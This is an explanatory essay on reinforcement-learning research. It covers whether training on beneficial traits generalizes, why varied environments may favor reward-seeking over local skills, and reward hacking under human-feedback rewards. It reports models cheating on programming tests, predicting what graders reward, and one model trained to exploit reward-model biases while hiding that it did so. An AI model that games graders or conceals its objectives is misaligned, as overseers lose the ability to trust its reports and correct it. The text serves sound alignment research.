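If bad behavior can spread from one kind of task to others, good behavior might too. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations in which a model is under pressure to behave badly or faces uncertainty, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. In one kind of conversation, the model had to admit that a scientific conclusion was uncertain instead of overstating it.

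These conversations made up a small part of an otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning run. The researchers compared the model with one trained from the same starting point, with the same amount of computing, but without these conversations. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and medical advice. The researchers had not trained it on any of these benchmarks, and many used different kinds of tasks and grading.

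In a stricter test, the researchers used only conversations about health. The model still improved on tests of reward hacking and deception that had nothing to do with health. When they left out all conversations about health and science, the model still gave better answers to medical questions, as judged by criteria that physicians wrote.

The improvements were also fairly hard to undo. Prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona reduced its performance less than the baseline's, while prompts meant to make it more helpful worked equally well on both. The researchers also trained models on bad medical advice, which can make a model misbehave in other areas. The model that had learned beneficial traits resisted this much better than its comparison model, but the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the advantage may come partly from reinforcement learning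 in general.

*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026), an independent replication of the study, obtained the main results with GPT-OSS-20B but much weaker ones with other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training conversations were not good enough to teach the newer models much, and that these models had less room to improve.

Jagadeesh and colleagues' results are good evidence that reinforcement learning need not make models worse outside the training tasks, but weaker evidence about the model's goal. A model that had become better at predicting what graders of honesty or safety reward would also improve on many honesty and safety benchmarks, and it would resist harmful prompts if it expected graders to reward resistance. The late version of o3 kept its promises for this kind of reason. Applying Højmark and colleagues' method to a model before and after training on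 beneficial traits would help show whether it had become more honest or only better at predicting what graders reward.

### Why varied training can favor general strategies

Varied training helped spread good behavior in these studies, but it may also help reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed the framework and checked it in several training setups. One of its predictions is that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies, such as seeking reward, that work in many environments (types of training task, each with its own way of scoring).

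A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts in training, divided equally among the environments. In each environment, it can succeed by using a local skill that works only there, which it tries in 10% of its attempts. It can also succeed in any environment by working out what the grader rewards, but it tries this in only 0.1% of attempts. Each success makes the model more likely to use the same strategy again.

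| Environments | Successes that reinforce each local skill | Successes that reinforce reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 |

With 10 environments, each local skill gets ten times as much reinforcement as reward-seeking. With 1,000, reward-seeking gets ten times as much as each local skill, because the model has little practice at any one task while every environment reinforces the general strategy. If reward-seeking were ten times rarer at the start, it would take ten times as many environments for it to get as much reinforcement as a local skill.

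*Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis on LessWrong, found a relationship of this kind in a toy model. The less likely reward-seeking was before training, the more varied the training had to be for the model to end up seeking reward. The boundary between the two outcomes was nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

The example assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over completely to the others. If only a tenth of it did, reward-seeking would need about 1,000 environments instead of 100 to match the local skills. This assumption matters because guessing what a medical grader rewards may be of little help with a programming test.

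Abilities and goals other than reward-seeking can also carry over between environments. In a discussion of *Physics of RL*, a reader pointed out that arithmetic is useful in many environments without being a form of reward-seeking. Understanding a request and trying to fulfill it is useful in many environments too, so varied training should also strengthen the intended goal, as long as the graders reward it. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over the intended goal where the graders reward something else. Developers therefore have good reason to check their graders before adding environments to a training run, because training with many flawed graders teaches a model that pursuing the score works in general.

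### Human feedback and other rewards

Little of this evidence comes from rewards based on human feedback. The grader in the o3 experiments scored code automatically, and Redwood's models learned from programming tests. Anthropic's model also learned to cheat on programming tasks, and human feedback was used only later, to repair the model. Samyani and Jozdien note that the details of OpenAI's data and environments for beneficial traits are unknown, so it is unclear how much of that reward came from human judgments.

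The argument that a model's goal can't be inferred from its scores does apply to RLHF, because it holds for any grader, including a reward model. It may even be stronger for RLHF. A policy has little to gain from guessing how a good set of tests works, but it can exploit a reward model's errors, as the experiments on overoptimization showed. The reward model also learns the errors of its human judges. Many training runs combine the two kinds of reward. Mallen and Shlegeris describe a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. A policy trained this way could learn to pursue the score from the tests and then the score from the reward model.

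It is less certain how easily a policy would learn this from human feedback alone. Programming tasks often contain clear clues about what a grader checks, which is one reason Højmark and colleagues started with them. Ordinary conversations contain few such clues. A chatbot could also earn high scores just by learning what people like, without any notion of a reward model. It might become sycophantic, which can do harm but doesn't depend on whether the chatbot believes anyone is grading it.

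Researchers have shown that they can deliberately train a model to target a reward model. Anthropic trained a language model to exploit biases in the reward models used for RLHF and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover its hidden objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released an open version so that others could test their own detection methods. Both models were trained to behave this way, so they can't show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

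Højmark and colleagues' method could help answer that question. The documents could describe a reward model that favors agreement and users who want to hear when they are wrong, and researchers could test versions of a chatbot from before and after RLHF. In a LessWrong discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers agreed the method could be used to study sycophancy, but said the team had done little to explore such uses.
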